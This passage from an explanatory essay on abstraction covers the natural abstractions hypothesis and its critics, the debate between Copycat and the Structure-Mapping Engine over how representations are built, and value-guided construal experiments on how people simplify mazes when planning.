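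The approximation doesn't extend to the first assumption, so Alice and Bob must still make exactly the same predictions about the two parts, which real learners rarely do. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent whose concepts leave some of the connection unexplained. For example, if Bob remembers only which side won, Alice can't recover the bias from his summary.

### Summaries that matter only to some

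One commenter on *What is Abstraction?* objects that a concept can be useful just because someone cares about it. He imagines that he and a friend want as many DNA strings as possible with a prime MD5 hash. A hash is a number produced by a fixed procedure that scrambles any text. He calls strings with a prime hash "ana" and the rest "kata". Whether a string is ana is a fact about the world that anyone with a sequencer could check. Almost nobody would need to know it, but for the two friends it is the most important fact about a piece of DNA.

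Wentworth replies that this is technically true but matters less than it seems. Writing DNA as a string of four symbols helps with a very wide range of goals, unlike knowing whether its hash is prime, which helps with very few. He adds that agents with different goals can still share methods of compression. If a text uses some characters far more often than others, giving the common ones short codes saves space, no matter what an agent later leaves out of the text.

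According to this reply, a summary is more natural the more goals it serves. That is still a substantial claim. The lights matter to a lamp-finding robot and not to a courier robot, but both need to know where the walls are. However, the view no longer settles which details a particular agent should keep, because an agent with an unusual goal may need a summary that almost no other agent would use.

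### Information that only the whole carries

Redundancy requires each part to reveal the summary, but some facts can't be learned from any single part. A stairway lamp often has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is lit when their positions match. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing only one gives no information about whether the lamp is lit, while seeing both is enough to know. Researchers call information that is available only from the parts together *synergistic*.

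Thane Ruthenis, who is working on how to learn well-structured models of the world, argues in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) that ordinary objects have the same feature. No single atom in a dog shows that it belongs to a dog, but an observer doesn't need all the atoms to tell. A head, a paw or a strand of DNA is enough. Sample size alone doesn't determine whether a set of atoms is enough, because a sample with a strand of DNA in it can identify the dog with far fewer atoms than a sample scattered across the body would need.

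An obvious reply is to choose bigger parts, as with the batches of flips. If the parts are the dog's head, its bark and its DNA, each one reveals the species. Ruthenis accepts this but points out that a dog's head might belong to a statue, so the parts are redundant only for someone who already knows that the object is an ordinary animal. Each part is also a pattern among many atoms, so the theory still has to explain how a learner finds it.

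He proposes computing, for every subset of the variables, a new variable that holds the information available only from the subset as a whole. The learner adds these to the original list and then looks for redundancy across the longer list. He acknowledges two problems. Two independent switches hold two bits of information, but adding a variable for whether they match makes the description three bits long, even though the method is meant to find the shortest one. The number of subsets is also unmanageable. The courier robot's 36 cells have nearly 69 billion, so any practical version would need a shortcut for choosing which subsets to try.

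### What the theorems leave open

Chan and colleagues think natural abstractions are worth studying, but they argue that the mathematics supports less of the hypothesis than readers might assume. One of their criticisms is that the choice of variables affects which information counts as redundant. Suppose two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The information is then no longer redundant, because the centre of mass reveals the side but the distance is close to zero in both cases.

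Defenders of the view can answer that physics favours some divisions over others, because things directly affect only what is near them. A description that mixes distant regions would then be a poor starting point. This may well rule out the strangest choices, but the centre of mass isn't one of them, and Chan and colleagues know of no good theory for extracting the right variables from a system. The 2025 theorem doesn't provide one, since it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the two parts.

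Another criticism is that translation may take too much computation. Some procedures are easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob used one to scramble a long summary before storing it, Alice's summary would still be a function of his, and the theorem would hold, but nobody could compute the translation in practice. Wentworth, answering a similar question under *What is Abstraction?*, says he had assumed unlimited computing power. He expects a theory that allows for limited computers to look much the same and to exclude scrambled summaries. Wentworth and Lorell likewise claim only that translation is possible in principle.

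Chan and colleagues also objected that results like the telephone theorem apply at infinite distance. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so a theory that covers only the information that survives at infinite distance would leave it out. The later theorem largely answers this objection, because it applies to two parts any distance apart and gives the size of the error.

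The hypothesis itself also has gaps. When Chan and colleagues wrote, no theorem showed that learning or evolution would produce natural abstractions, or that these abstractions form a list of separate concepts. For example, a gear's speed and its temperature are both redundant across its parts, but so is any weighted sum of the two, and nobody uses such sums as concepts. Wentworth and Lorell still describe convergence between minds as outside their main question.

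### An object that keeps changing cells

The *glider* raises a different difficulty. It is a pattern of five live cells in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is either alive or dead and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. As the grid updates, the glider changes shape, then returns to its original shape a little further along the diagonal. It moves across the grid by repeating this cycle.

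Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, asks which variables the glider in the Game of Life is an abstraction over. They can't be the five cells where it started, or any other small set of cells, because the glider soon leaves them. The problem is common elsewhere. When a dog crosses a room, the light from it reaches different cells of the observer's eye at each moment. Someone can also learn of the same event through a window, a video or a newspaper article.

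A permanent assignment of cells to objects cannot describe a glider, but a fixed map can if it takes the whole grid as its input and applies a rule such as "search everywhere for this pattern and report where it is". Ruthenis tried treating such objects as variables over the whole world and found that the approach "got very clunky very fast", because the rule needs a special provision for every form the object might take.

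Ruthenis's proposed repair starts with a learner that already knows some abstractions and how likely they are to occur together. Someone who sees a dog now can expect to see the same dog a moment later, perhaps with its owner nearby. The learner uses such expectations to choose transformations of the data that are likely to be useful, and tries them until a familiar pattern appears. With a glider, it would shift its view of the grid a little along the diagonal and find the same pattern of five cells. Convolutional neural networks, a common design for recognising images, already do something like this for position by applying the same feature detectors across the image. Ruthenis wants a version that also handles changes of viewpoint, medium and internal construction.

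He hasn't worked out the mathematics, and he introduces the idea by supposing that an impossibly powerful computer has already calculated the probabilities. One commenter doubts that a learner needs to search. The learner could watch a lone glider for 1,000 steps and find its trail directly by picking out every cell that changed. With either method, the concept "glider" can stay fixed, but the learner has to keep working out which cells it applies to.

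### Do separate learners reach the same concepts?

Neural networks offer a more direct test than human language, because researchers can train many of them and compare their internals. The evidence that Chan and colleagues had collected by 2023 was mixed. Some of it supports convergence. Separately trained image networks often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and researchers can often line up one network's internal representations with another's.

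The evidence against this hypothesis includes a 2015 finding by Yixuan Li and colleagues that some features appeared in one network but not in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2019 that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently on later tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on a type of abstract algebra problem. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. This last result counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, since one might expect an exact mathematical task to have a single best solution. But an algebra problem lacks the noise and distance that the telephone theorem relies on, so the result is weaker evidence against a claim about physical objects.

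Wentworth and Lorell are more confident. They cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), along with the practical success of merging separate networks, as signs that modern networks largely converge on common representations. They call convergence the default outcome. If their view is right, we should expect networks to be similar. But networks that learn from much the same human-made pictures and text could also be similar because they pick up the same concepts from the people who made them.

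Later work on *sparse autoencoders* makes it harder to say what the shared concepts are. These tools rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Wentworth and Lorell cite an early paper on them as evidence that networks contain concepts humans can recognise. Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not yield one canonical set of features. This is evidence against treating the features such a tool finds as the network's natural abstractions, but the network may still have them, since the fault may lie with the tool.

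A sharper test would start from a system whose natural latent is already known, such as a simulated gas. Researchers could train networks of different designs to predict one region of the gas from another, using separate data and never mentioning temperature. A simple calculation that recovered the temperature from every network's internal activity would support the view, and would support it more strongly if the networks had been trained for different purposes. If the networks predicted well but recovering the temperature took a great deal of computation, the objection about how much computation translation requires would be right. If the networks' concepts shifted gradually as their goals changed, without settling on a common few, that would count against the claim that natural abstractions form a short list.

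One network that fails to converge would not refute the hypothesis, because Wentworth claims only that many kinds of mind share abstractions. He told AXRP that his mathematics did not yet address which kinds. Chan and colleagues give his working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which is too loose for anyone to predict which networks should agree.

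## The view that representations are built while they are being used

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and several of his students held that an agent often can't decide how to describe a situation until it has begun to think about it, so the description and the thinking have to develop together. This differs from searching a grid for gliders, where the learner already has the concept it needs.

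Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, give the fullest argument for this view. By high-level perception they mean making sense of raw data in terms of concepts, which covers anything from hearing sadness in a voice to understanding one political scandal in terms of another. They start from the fact that the same input can look different in different contexts. A kitchen chair is a seat to someone laying the table and a step to someone changing a light bulb. If a separate module finished describing the chair before any thinking began, it would have no information about what the description was for, so it could not choose the right one. Chalmers and colleagues conclude that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle.

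One answer is that the module could output every possible description and leave the choice to later thinking. This would work for small inputs, such as a string of six letters, which can be cut into consecutive groups in only 32 ways. But a string of 100 letters can be cut in 2⁹⁹ ways (about 6 × 10²⁹), and something would still have to pick one. That is a good reason to build descriptions as the need for them becomes clear. It doesn't prove that building and thinking are a single process, and much of the later dispute is about that further claim.

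### Programs that start from finished descriptions

Chalmers and colleagues criticize programs that work from descriptions a researcher has written by hand. One is BACON, a model of scientific discovery that looks for laws in tables of data. If such a program finds a law that links the planets' distances from the sun to the lengths of their years, whoever chose to put just those two quantities in the table has already made much of the discovery.

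Another is the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which models how people draw analogies. It implements a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, and its input is two lists of statements, for example about the solar system and the atom. SME compares them in three steps:

1. It pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "revolves around".
2. It discards inconsistent pairings. Each item may correspond to only one item on the other side, and if two statements correspond, so must the things they are about.
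3. It combines the remaining pairs into a few overall interpretations, and ranks connected systems of relations above scattered similarities.

SME then copies any statement that appears in only one list into the other as a guess. If the first list explains why planets revolve around the sun, SME can propose a similar explanation for electrons.

That match is possible because the programmer wrote "revolves around" in both lists. Chalmers and colleagues complain that these programs receive small descriptions with the relevant facts already picked out, and they expect hand-coding to "prove to be a dead end".

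### How Copycat works

Their alternative is Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles and has to work out its own description of the letters. In a typical puzzle, abc becomes abd, and the program must decide what mrrjjj becomes. The obvious answer is mrrkkk, which comes from treating the three j's as a unit and moving them all to the next letter. But mrrjjj can also be read as groups of one, two and three letters, and increasing the last number by one gives mrrjjjj.

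Hofstadter and Mitchell's *The Copycat Project* describes three main components. The *Slipnet* is a network of about 60 permanent concepts, including the letters, "successor", "sameness", "group", "opposite" and a few small numbers. Each concept has an activation level that measures how relevant it currently seems. The links between concepts have lengths that change during a run. If "opposite" becomes active, for instance, the link between "successor" and "predecessor" gets shorter, and the program becomes more likely to replace one with the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this replacement a *slippage*.

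Every concept also has a fixed *depth*, which is roughly how far it is from being directly visible. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deeper concepts stay active longer and resist slippage more. Depth differs from level of description, because "poodle", "dog" and "mammal" can all describe the same animal, while the letter a, "successor" and "opposite" describe different aspects of a puzzle.

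The *Workspace* holds the strings and the temporary structures the program has built on them. These include bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, and correspondences between strings.

Small pieces of code called *codelets* build the representation. They wait to run in the third component, the *Coderack*. Mitchell (1990), in *Copycat*, lists 24 types. Three codelets usually have to run before a structure appears. A scout checks whether there is reason to build it, a tester calculates how strong it would be, and a builder tries to put it in place, which may mean competing with existing structures. The program picks the next codelet at random, with better odds for more urgent ones. If it always picked the most urgent, the others would never run, and the program would miss descriptions that looked unpromising at first.

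A number from 0 to 100, called the *temperature*, controls how random these choices are. It is high when the Workspace contains little structure, falls as the program builds strong structures that fit together, and can rise again if the program dismantles them. Suppose one letter has twice the weight of another when a codelet chooses between them. At a moderate temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose the first letter. At a very high temperature, it is almost equally likely to choose either, and at a very low one, it is much more than twice as likely to choose the first.

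### From letters to groups to numbers

Mitchell's account of the codelets makes it possible to trace a route to mrrjjjj. The order varies from run to run, but the program has to make roughly these changes:

1. The strings start as separate letters, and the temperature is 100. The only information about each letter is which letter it is and, for some letters, where it stands in the string.
2. A scout picks the two r's and proposes a sameness bond. If the proposal passes its test, a builder adds the bond. Other codelets bond the j's to each other and link a to b and b to c as successors.
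3. Bonded letters become groups. The program can now treat rr and jjj as single objects, and the individual j's attract less attention.
4. The successor bonds in abc activate the concept "successor" in the Slipnet, which sends out scouts to look for more of them. They find none between m, r and j, which are not neighbours in the alphabet.
5. A codelet describes rr by its length, 2. This makes a length description of jjj more likely, since the program favours types of description it has already used in the same string. It also has to treat the single m as a group of one.
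6. The lengths 1, 2 and 3 are successors, so the whole string becomes a successor group and can correspond to abc.
7. The rule for the original change was to replace the rightmost letter by its successor. "Letter" slips to "group", and the alphabet slips to length. The new rule replaces the length of the rightmost group by its successor, which turns three j's into four.

The description gets coarser at step 3, when letters become groups. At step 5 the program keeps the groups but describes them by a different variable, and the string has the same pattern as abc only after this change. To write the answer, the program has to return to the letters, because "1, 2, 4" doesn't record that the last group consists of j's.

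A fixed scheme would handle this range of puzzles poorly. Always describing strings by the lengths of their groups would turn abc and ijk into 1, 1, 1 and lose the alphabetical order that matters in both. If the program instead kept the letters and ignored the lengths, it would never find the numerical pattern in mrrjjj. After a run, anyone can write down an abstraction map that would have produced the successful description, but during the run the program has to find which map the puzzle needs.

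### The answers Copycat gives

Mitchell ran the program on the mrrjjj puzzle 1,000 times. She recorded the temperature at the end of each run as a rough measure of how well the program's structures supported its answer. A lower temperature meant better support. She also gave the puzzle to 34 students, who could offer more than one answer.

| Answer | How Copycat reaches it | Frequency in 1,000 runs | Average final temperature | Students who gave it |
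|---|---|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | Moves the whole group of j's to the next letter | About 700 | 43 | 19 |
| mrrjjk | Moves only the last letter | A distant second | 50 | 12 |
| mrrjkk | Groups only the last two j's | Uncommon | 46 | 2, for another reason |
| mrrjjjj | Adds one to the length of the last group | Uncommon | 20 | 1 |
| mrrddd | Replaces the last group with d's | Very rare | 46 | 0 |
| mrrjjd | Replaces the last letter with d | Very rare | 61 | 0 |

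Copycat seldom reaches the numerical description, but the temperature is far lower when it does. It seldom gets there partly because its designers made it less likely to use numbers, especially larger ones, to reflect that people recognise pairs easily and groups of five poorly. Mitchell intended the survey to compare the range of answers, not their frequencies, and by that measure Copycat does fairly well but not perfectly. It can't give the students' answers that depend on "the third letter", a concept it lacks, and it sometimes splits the j's for no good reason.

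On an easier puzzle, where ijk replaces mrrjjj, 980 of 1,000 runs ended in ijl. In one typical run that Mitchell follows, the temperature was still 91 after 60 codelets, fell to 40 after 165 as the program came to represent both strings as runs of successors, and ended at 12 after 260. Random choices among codelets can therefore lead to quite predictable answers. But the temperature is a flawed measure of how good an answer is. The answer ijd scored almost as well as ijl, which Mitchell attributes to a formula that gives too little weight to the quality of the rule.

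The puzzle with xyz shows what happens when a description stops working. Copycat's alphabet doesn't wrap round, so z has no successor. On 98 per cent of runs the program tried to replace z with its successor and failed, and it met this obstacle nine times per run on average. Most runs ended with xyd. In a much smaller number, the program changed which parts of the two strings it matched. It paired a, the first letter of the alphabet, with z, the last, and read the second string backwards. Instead of replacing the rightmost letter with its successor, it then replaced the leftmost with its predecessor, which gave wyz, the answer with the lowest average temperature.

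Copycat is good evidence that a system can build a description while using it. But it builds all its descriptions from the same 60 or so concepts, adds no permanent new ones, and starts every run from the same state. The way it groups the letters of a particular string fits the process account, while the vocabulary it has for doing so fits the fixed-scheme account.

### Taking turns without merging

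In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defend SME. They agree that building a description and using it affect each other, but they deny that this makes the two inseparable. The lungs and the heart depend on each other, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying breathing and circulation as separate systems. Similarly, one part of a program can build descriptions while another compares them, with each responding to the other's results. Forbus and colleagues call these processes interleaved. They add that Mitchell's own later analysis of Copycat divides it into parts that build representations and parts that compare them.

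Their main example is PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that learns physical theories by analogy and uses SME as one of its components. In one test, its input was a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat, and it built one as follows:

1. PHINEAS tried to explain the changes with the physical theories it already had, and failed.
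2. It searched its store of explained examples for similar behaviour. The best candidate was a case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal.
3. SME compared the two behaviours and matched temperature with pressure.
4. PHINEAS used these matches to propose a new process, which amounts to heat flow. It assumed that temperature plays the role in this process that pressure plays in liquid flow.
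5. The proposal had gaps. PHINEAS didn't know what corresponded to the liquid, or what path the heat took. It used background knowledge to help fill them: a path for fluid is a kind of connection, and an object immersed in water is in contact with it.
6. It repeated the matching with this extra knowledge until the theory was detailed enough to test, and then checked whether the theory could explain the original temperatures.

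Falkenhainer calls the alternation between matching and checking the map/analyse cycle. The comparison with liquid flow raises questions about the brick that the original description didn't answer, so the program extends the description. SME remains a separate component throughout, and other programs use it for other purposes.

PHINEAS is a strong reply to the claim that building a representation cannot, in principle, be separated from using it. The program separates the two jobs, and its representation still grows in response to how it is used. PHINEAS is a weaker reply to the complaint about hand-coding, because it started with a description in terms of temperature. The brick also has a colour, a weight and a price, but PHINEAS did not have to discover that temperature was what mattered. It adds to the description it receives, whereas Copycat has to decide how to divide up the string.

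Forbus and colleagues suggest how the cycle could extend to vision. They describe an experiment by Medin and colleagues in which people listed what two drawings of a creature had in common. When an ambiguous drawing appeared next to a creature with three prongs, people said that both had three, and next to one with four, they said that both had four. This is a clear case of context changing what people see, as Chalmers and colleagues argue it does. But a system of separate parts might produce the same result by first registering only some bumps, then comparing the drawings, then looking again to see whether the doubtful bump should count as a prong. Forbus and colleagues present this as a conjecture, supported by one related simulation. They also note that nobody could see six prongs in the ambiguous drawing, so the drawing limits what context can do.

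### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides accept that comparing two things can change how a person conceives of one or both of them, but they disagree about where flexibility comes from. Copycat can match different concepts if its designers have linked them in the Slipnet, while SME generally requires relations to be identical. Forbus and colleagues nevertheless argue that Copycat is less flexible than SME. Copycat's designers chose every link and every depth by hand, so it can't make a match they didn't foresee. Suppose the puzzle is what "Mercury, Venus, Earth" becomes if abc becomes abd. SME could answer "Mercury, Venus, Mars" by matching alphabetical order with order of distance from the sun. Copycat could do this only if someone had linked those two orderings in advance.

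The criticism of Copycat is fair, but SME's success depends on how someone writes the input. Forbus and colleagues themselves point out that SME can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if "louder" and "bigger" are two separate relations. It can if the statements are written as "Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's" and "Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's". Both wordings state the same facts, but SME finds the analogy only in the second. Their preferred remedy is *re-representation*, in which the system breaks down relations that don't match and looks for parts that do. This accepts much of what Chalmers and colleagues wanted, since the system now changes its description because of the comparison. It is still an open question how much of the description the system can settle beforehand.

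The two groups also dispute whether the small world of letters distorts the problem. Hofstadter and Mitchell chose it because it isolates general questions about concepts. Forbus and colleagues reply that Copycat's input is already a tidy list of symbols, with no images of letters, and that the larger domain is the harder test. By their count, PHINEAS used 88 relations in the brick example and Copycat used 15 on the ijk puzzle. The comparison shows that SME can work with more than a handful of facts, but it is weak evidence of flexibility, because a program can have a long description and still be unable to reorganise it.

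Memory is a more serious problem for Copycat, which can't be reminded of an earlier puzzle or learn a general pattern from one it has solved. PHINEAS found its explanation by searching past cases, and it could reuse its new theory of heat. Forbus and colleagues say that the search was the least psychologically plausible part of the program, because it relied on an index designed for physical behaviour. Still, an agent that kept none of the descriptions it built would repeat a lot of work.

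The two groups even disagree about what would count as success. Hofstadter wanted to model exceptional thinkers and thought that talking informally with a few people could show whether a program's answers were plausible. Forbus and colleagues prefer experiments on people with no stake in the theory, partly because people can't observe all their own mental processes. Their objection is a good one, because whether a researcher's friends find an answer clever may depend more on the friends than on the program.

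### Abstraction as a skill

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argues in *Abstraction in Perceptual Symbol Systems* (2003) that abstraction is the skill of building a temporary interpretation of a particular thing, such as a table, when a person needs one. On his account, memory contains no permanent, complete summary of the category "table".

Barsalou explains this skill in terms of *simulators*, which re-create aspects of earlier perception and action. People have simulators for properties, such as "flat", and for relations, such as "above". They interpret a table by applying some of these simulators to the parts they see or imagine. Someone laying the table might use "flat" and "room for four", while someone fixing a wobble might use "leg" and "loose". Some combinations become habits, so the same interpretation tends to recur in familiar situations. Barsalou can therefore explain why concepts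 seem stable without assuming that people store a finished summary.

The example of the creature with three or four prongs supports the idea that interpretation depends on the occasion. Solomon and Barsalou (2001) found more specific evidence that confirming a pony has a mane later helped people confirm that a horse has one, while confirming that a lion has a mane helped less. If people used the same abstract concept of a mane each time, the lion should have helped as much as the pony.

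This result could also occur if people store a general concept of a mane and recall what particular manes look like. Mahon and Caramazza (2008) argue more broadly that activity in sensory and motor systems may spread from an abstract concept without being part of it. Evidence that people re-create perceptual detail therefore doesn't show that they lack stored abstractions.

Research on children gives some reason to think that people do store summaries. Forbus and colleagues cite a study by Kotovsky and Gentner in which four-year-olds had to match patterns across different dimensions, such as black-grey-black with big-little-big. At first, they did no better than chance. They improved after intensive practice within one dimension, or after learning a word for the pattern, such as a word for symmetry. This suggests that a child can learn a way of describing things and apply it to new cases.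 Barsalou could reasonably reply that the child has learned a new habit of interpretation, but this makes the two accounts hard to tell apart, because a reliable habit and a stored summary can produce the same behaviour.

The philosophers Michael Stuart and Anatolii Kozlov argue that some abstraction in science adds content as well as removing it. Copycat does something similar in its best answer to mrrjjj. The program drops the identities of the letters but adds the idea that 1, 2 and 3 form a series, which is not in its initial description of the string. An abstraction map can record which strings share that series, but it doesn't explain how an agent came to look for numbers in a row of letters.

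## The view that people pick a level of detail for each task

An agent could decide which details to look for by estimating how much each would improve its plan. The cognitive scientist Mark Ho and his colleagues think people do something like this. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) uses the word *construal* for a simplified version of a task that someone forms to plan with. In their theory, *value-guided construal*, a good construal includes a detail only if the improvement to the plan outweighs the effort of keeping that detail in mind.

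Someone who forms a new construal for each task avoids the main weakness of a fixed map, which may leave out what the next task needs. But they have to choose a construal every time, and choosing takes effort. Ho and colleagues agree with Hofstadter's group that a description should depend on what it is for. But in the basic version of Ho and colleagues' model, the agent finishes choosing the description before it starts to plan.

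### Choosing a construal and planning with it

The model has two nested loops. The inner loop works out the best plan for a given construal. The outer loop compares construals by how well their plans turn out and picks one.

A construal here is a set of causes and their effects. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone moving around a living room, where pulling the coffee table moves it and walking into the couch stops them. If the person's construal includes the table but not the couch, they may plan to drag the table backwards but stumble over the couch when they try.

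Each effect φᵢ assigns a probability to every possible next state *s*′, given the present state *s* and the action *a*. A construal *c* contains some of these effects, and the agent predicts what will happen by multiplying them:

*P*_c(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), over all φᵢ in *c*

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the products by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying is one of several ways to combine partial models, and it lets any single effect rule out an outcome. In the researchers' mazes, the ordinary effect of pressing an arrow key is to move one cell with probability 0.99999 and stay put with probability 0.00001. An obstacle's effect assigns zero probability to entering its cell. If the construal includes the obstacle, staying put is the only outcome left, and its probability rises to 1.

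The simplified task has the same states, actions and rewards as the full one. A courier robot using such a construal would still plan over all 36 cells but might leave out a trolley in the corner. State abstraction instead merges cells.

The *value of representation* for a construal is

VOR(*c*) = *U*(π_c) − |*c*|

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, *U*(π_c) is the utility of carrying out that plan in the real task, and |*c*| is the number of effects in the construal. It matters that the utility comes from the real task. If the agent judged each plan by the construal that produced it, ignoring every obstacle would always look best, because an empty maze never seems longer than a cluttered one.

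### A maze with two obstacles

In an invented maze, a player has to reach a goal six cells east and two cells south of the start. A wall six cells long begins directly south of the start and runs east, so the player has to go six cells east before turning south. A crate stands beyond the goal, where no short route passes. The player loses one point for every attempted move, including moves that the wall blocks.

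A player who knows about the wall needs eight moves. One who ignores it thinks east and south are equally good from each of the first six cells. Suppose this player chooses between them at random, and chooses again after each bump. On average they hit the wall once per cell, which adds six wasted moves and brings the total to 14. A real player would notice the wall after the first bump, but the model evaluates the plan as if the player never revised it.

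| Obstacles in the construal | Utility in the real maze | Number of obstacles | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| Wall only | −8 | 1 | −9 |
| Crate only | −14 | 1 | −15 |
| Both | −8 | 2 | −10 |

The best construal includes the wall and leaves out the crate. If the wall were only one cell long, ignoring it would waste one move on average, and representing it would also take away one point, so the player would do equally well either way. This result depends on the assumption that keeping one obstacle in mind lowers the score as much as one extra move. Ho and colleagues count effects because this is a simple measure of complexity, and they acknowledge that a richer model could use other penalties.

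They also allow for people not always choosing the best construal. In their main predictions, the probability of a construal is proportional to exp(VOR/0.1), so a construal with a VOR one point higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely. The chance that a person will represent an obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

### What people noticed and remembered

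Ho and colleagues tested these predictions on people who moved a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven obstacles. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and, after each one, rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of obstacles that, according to the model, they were more likely to represent. Reported awareness was 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation increase in that probability.

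Another experiment tested whether people noticed these obstacles only while steering around them. The obstacles disappeared after the first move, so people had to plan the route in advance. On half the trials, the maze ended after two moves and the questions began immediately. The model still predicted which obstacles people would report.

A more demanding experiment separated an obstacle's importance from its distance to the route. For example, an obstacle that closes off the left side of a maze can be the reason to go right, even though the best route never comes near it. Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with important obstacles far from the best route. They showed 78 people two possible positions for an obstacle and asked which one had been in the maze and how confident they were. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

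Two control studies tested whether people would have remembered the same obstacles without planning. In one, 88 new participants watched for a red dot on patterns that looked exactly like the mazes, for as long as earlier participants had spent planning. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route an earlier participant had taken. Both groups then answered the same memory questions. The value-guided model still helped predict the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, so seeing the maze and walking through it don't fully explain the result.

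Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors. Two were based on *heuristic search*, in which a planner examines promising sequences of moves without first simplifying the maze. Such a planner might notice an obstacle just because its search ran into it. Two more came from theories about how people predict future positions and choose subgoals, and the other six measured distance or timing, such as an obstacle's distance from the start. They combined all the predictors, then removed them one at a time. On each of nine measures of attention and memory, removing value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

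These experiments are good evidence that people attend to details that affect their plans. They give less support to the claim that people "optimally balance" complexity and usefulness, because people's responses can correlate with an ideal without matching it. Ho and colleagues extended the model so that a person could revise the construal during planning, with a penalty only for newly added obstacles. With four parameters fitted to each measure, this version explained 30 to 87 per cent of the variation in average responses across obstacles.

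### Attention spills over to nearby obstacles

Some of the remaining variation follows a pattern. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of these data sets and ran a new experiment. In all three data sets, people tended to be more aware of an obstacle when they were highly aware of the obstacles closest to it, and less aware of it when they were highly aware of those furthest away. This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how useful each obstacle was.

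The pattern suggests that people attend to areas of the maze, so useless obstacles get attention if they are next to useful ones. In the new experiment, people planned while an eye tracker checked that they kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. Attention can shift without the eyes moving, so the result doesn't depend on people looking longer at some obstacles.

People's reports came closer to the ideal construal when most of the important obstacles were in either the left or the right half of the maze. The researchers didn't find a consistent effect for the top and bottom halves. In three of the twelve new mazes, people tended to concentrate on the wrong side.

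Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues revised the model by replacing each obstacle's predicted probability with a weighted average of that probability and those of its neighbours within three squares. Suppose the original model gives an important obstacle a probability of 0.9 and the useless one beside it 0.1. With equal weights, both become 0.5. The revised model fitted people's reports better in all three data sets, but in the new experiment it did better only when important obstacles were on both sides of the maze.

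The size of this effect varied between people. People with stronger spillover also tended to divide obstacles more sharply into ones they noticed and ones they didn't. Fitting a separate width of attention to each person improved the predictions considerably, but the researchers urge caution because they had few trials per person.

The revised model describes the result of spillover better than it explains how people choose what to represent. It calculates the ideal probabilities and then blurs them, so a person whose attention worked this way would already need to know which obstacles mattered.

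### Keeping a simplification after it stops helping

People may also keep a construal for too long. In the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. Many didn't think to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf. They accepted this solution when they saw it, so they didn't lack knowledge about boxes. Psychologists call this mistake *functional fixedness*.

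In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023), Ho, Cohen and Griffiths attribute this rigidity to the mental effort of representing details and of switching from one kind of representation to another. They tested this in two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults. In the task, which Ho describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people navigated mazes made of notched blocks. The notches were of little use at first, so treating each block as solid made planning easier. In later mazes, the notches offered shortcuts, but people tended to keep ignoring them.

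Some of this persistence can be sensible if switching carries a penalty. Suppose that changing to a construal that includes the notches loses five points once and then gains two points per maze. A person then does better to keep ignoring the notches unless at least three mazes remain.

A theory with a switching cost could explain almost any stubborn behaviour by making the cost large enough. This objection is weaker against Ho, Cohen and Griffiths's model, because it also accounted for reaction times and for people's good choices. But people may have persisted because they didn't realise they could gain anything by looking at the blocks again, since ignoring a useful notch never causes a collision, only a longer route.

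### The cost of finding the best construal

The original model also does not explain how people find a good construal. Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by trying every possible one. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷, or 128, construals, and the calculation requires making a plan for each and testing it in the real maze. With 20 obstacles there are more than a million. Testing the plans also requires the full map, which the construal was supposed to make unnecessary. An agent that could do all this would usually save effort by planning once with every obstacle included.

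Ho and colleagues present their calculation as a standard for what an ideal planner with limited capacity would represent, not as a description of the steps people go through. They leave how people approximate it to later research. This is reasonable, and the standard has already been useful, since the spillover from nearby obstacles shows up as a departure from it. However, the broader claim that construals make human planning efficient also depends on how much effort it takes to find them.

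Experience could narrow the search. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add learned habits of attention to the model. In their example, a driver from North Dakota has learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may be inclined to ignore it. The probability of a construal then depends on its value plus a bias for or against the kinds of object it contains.

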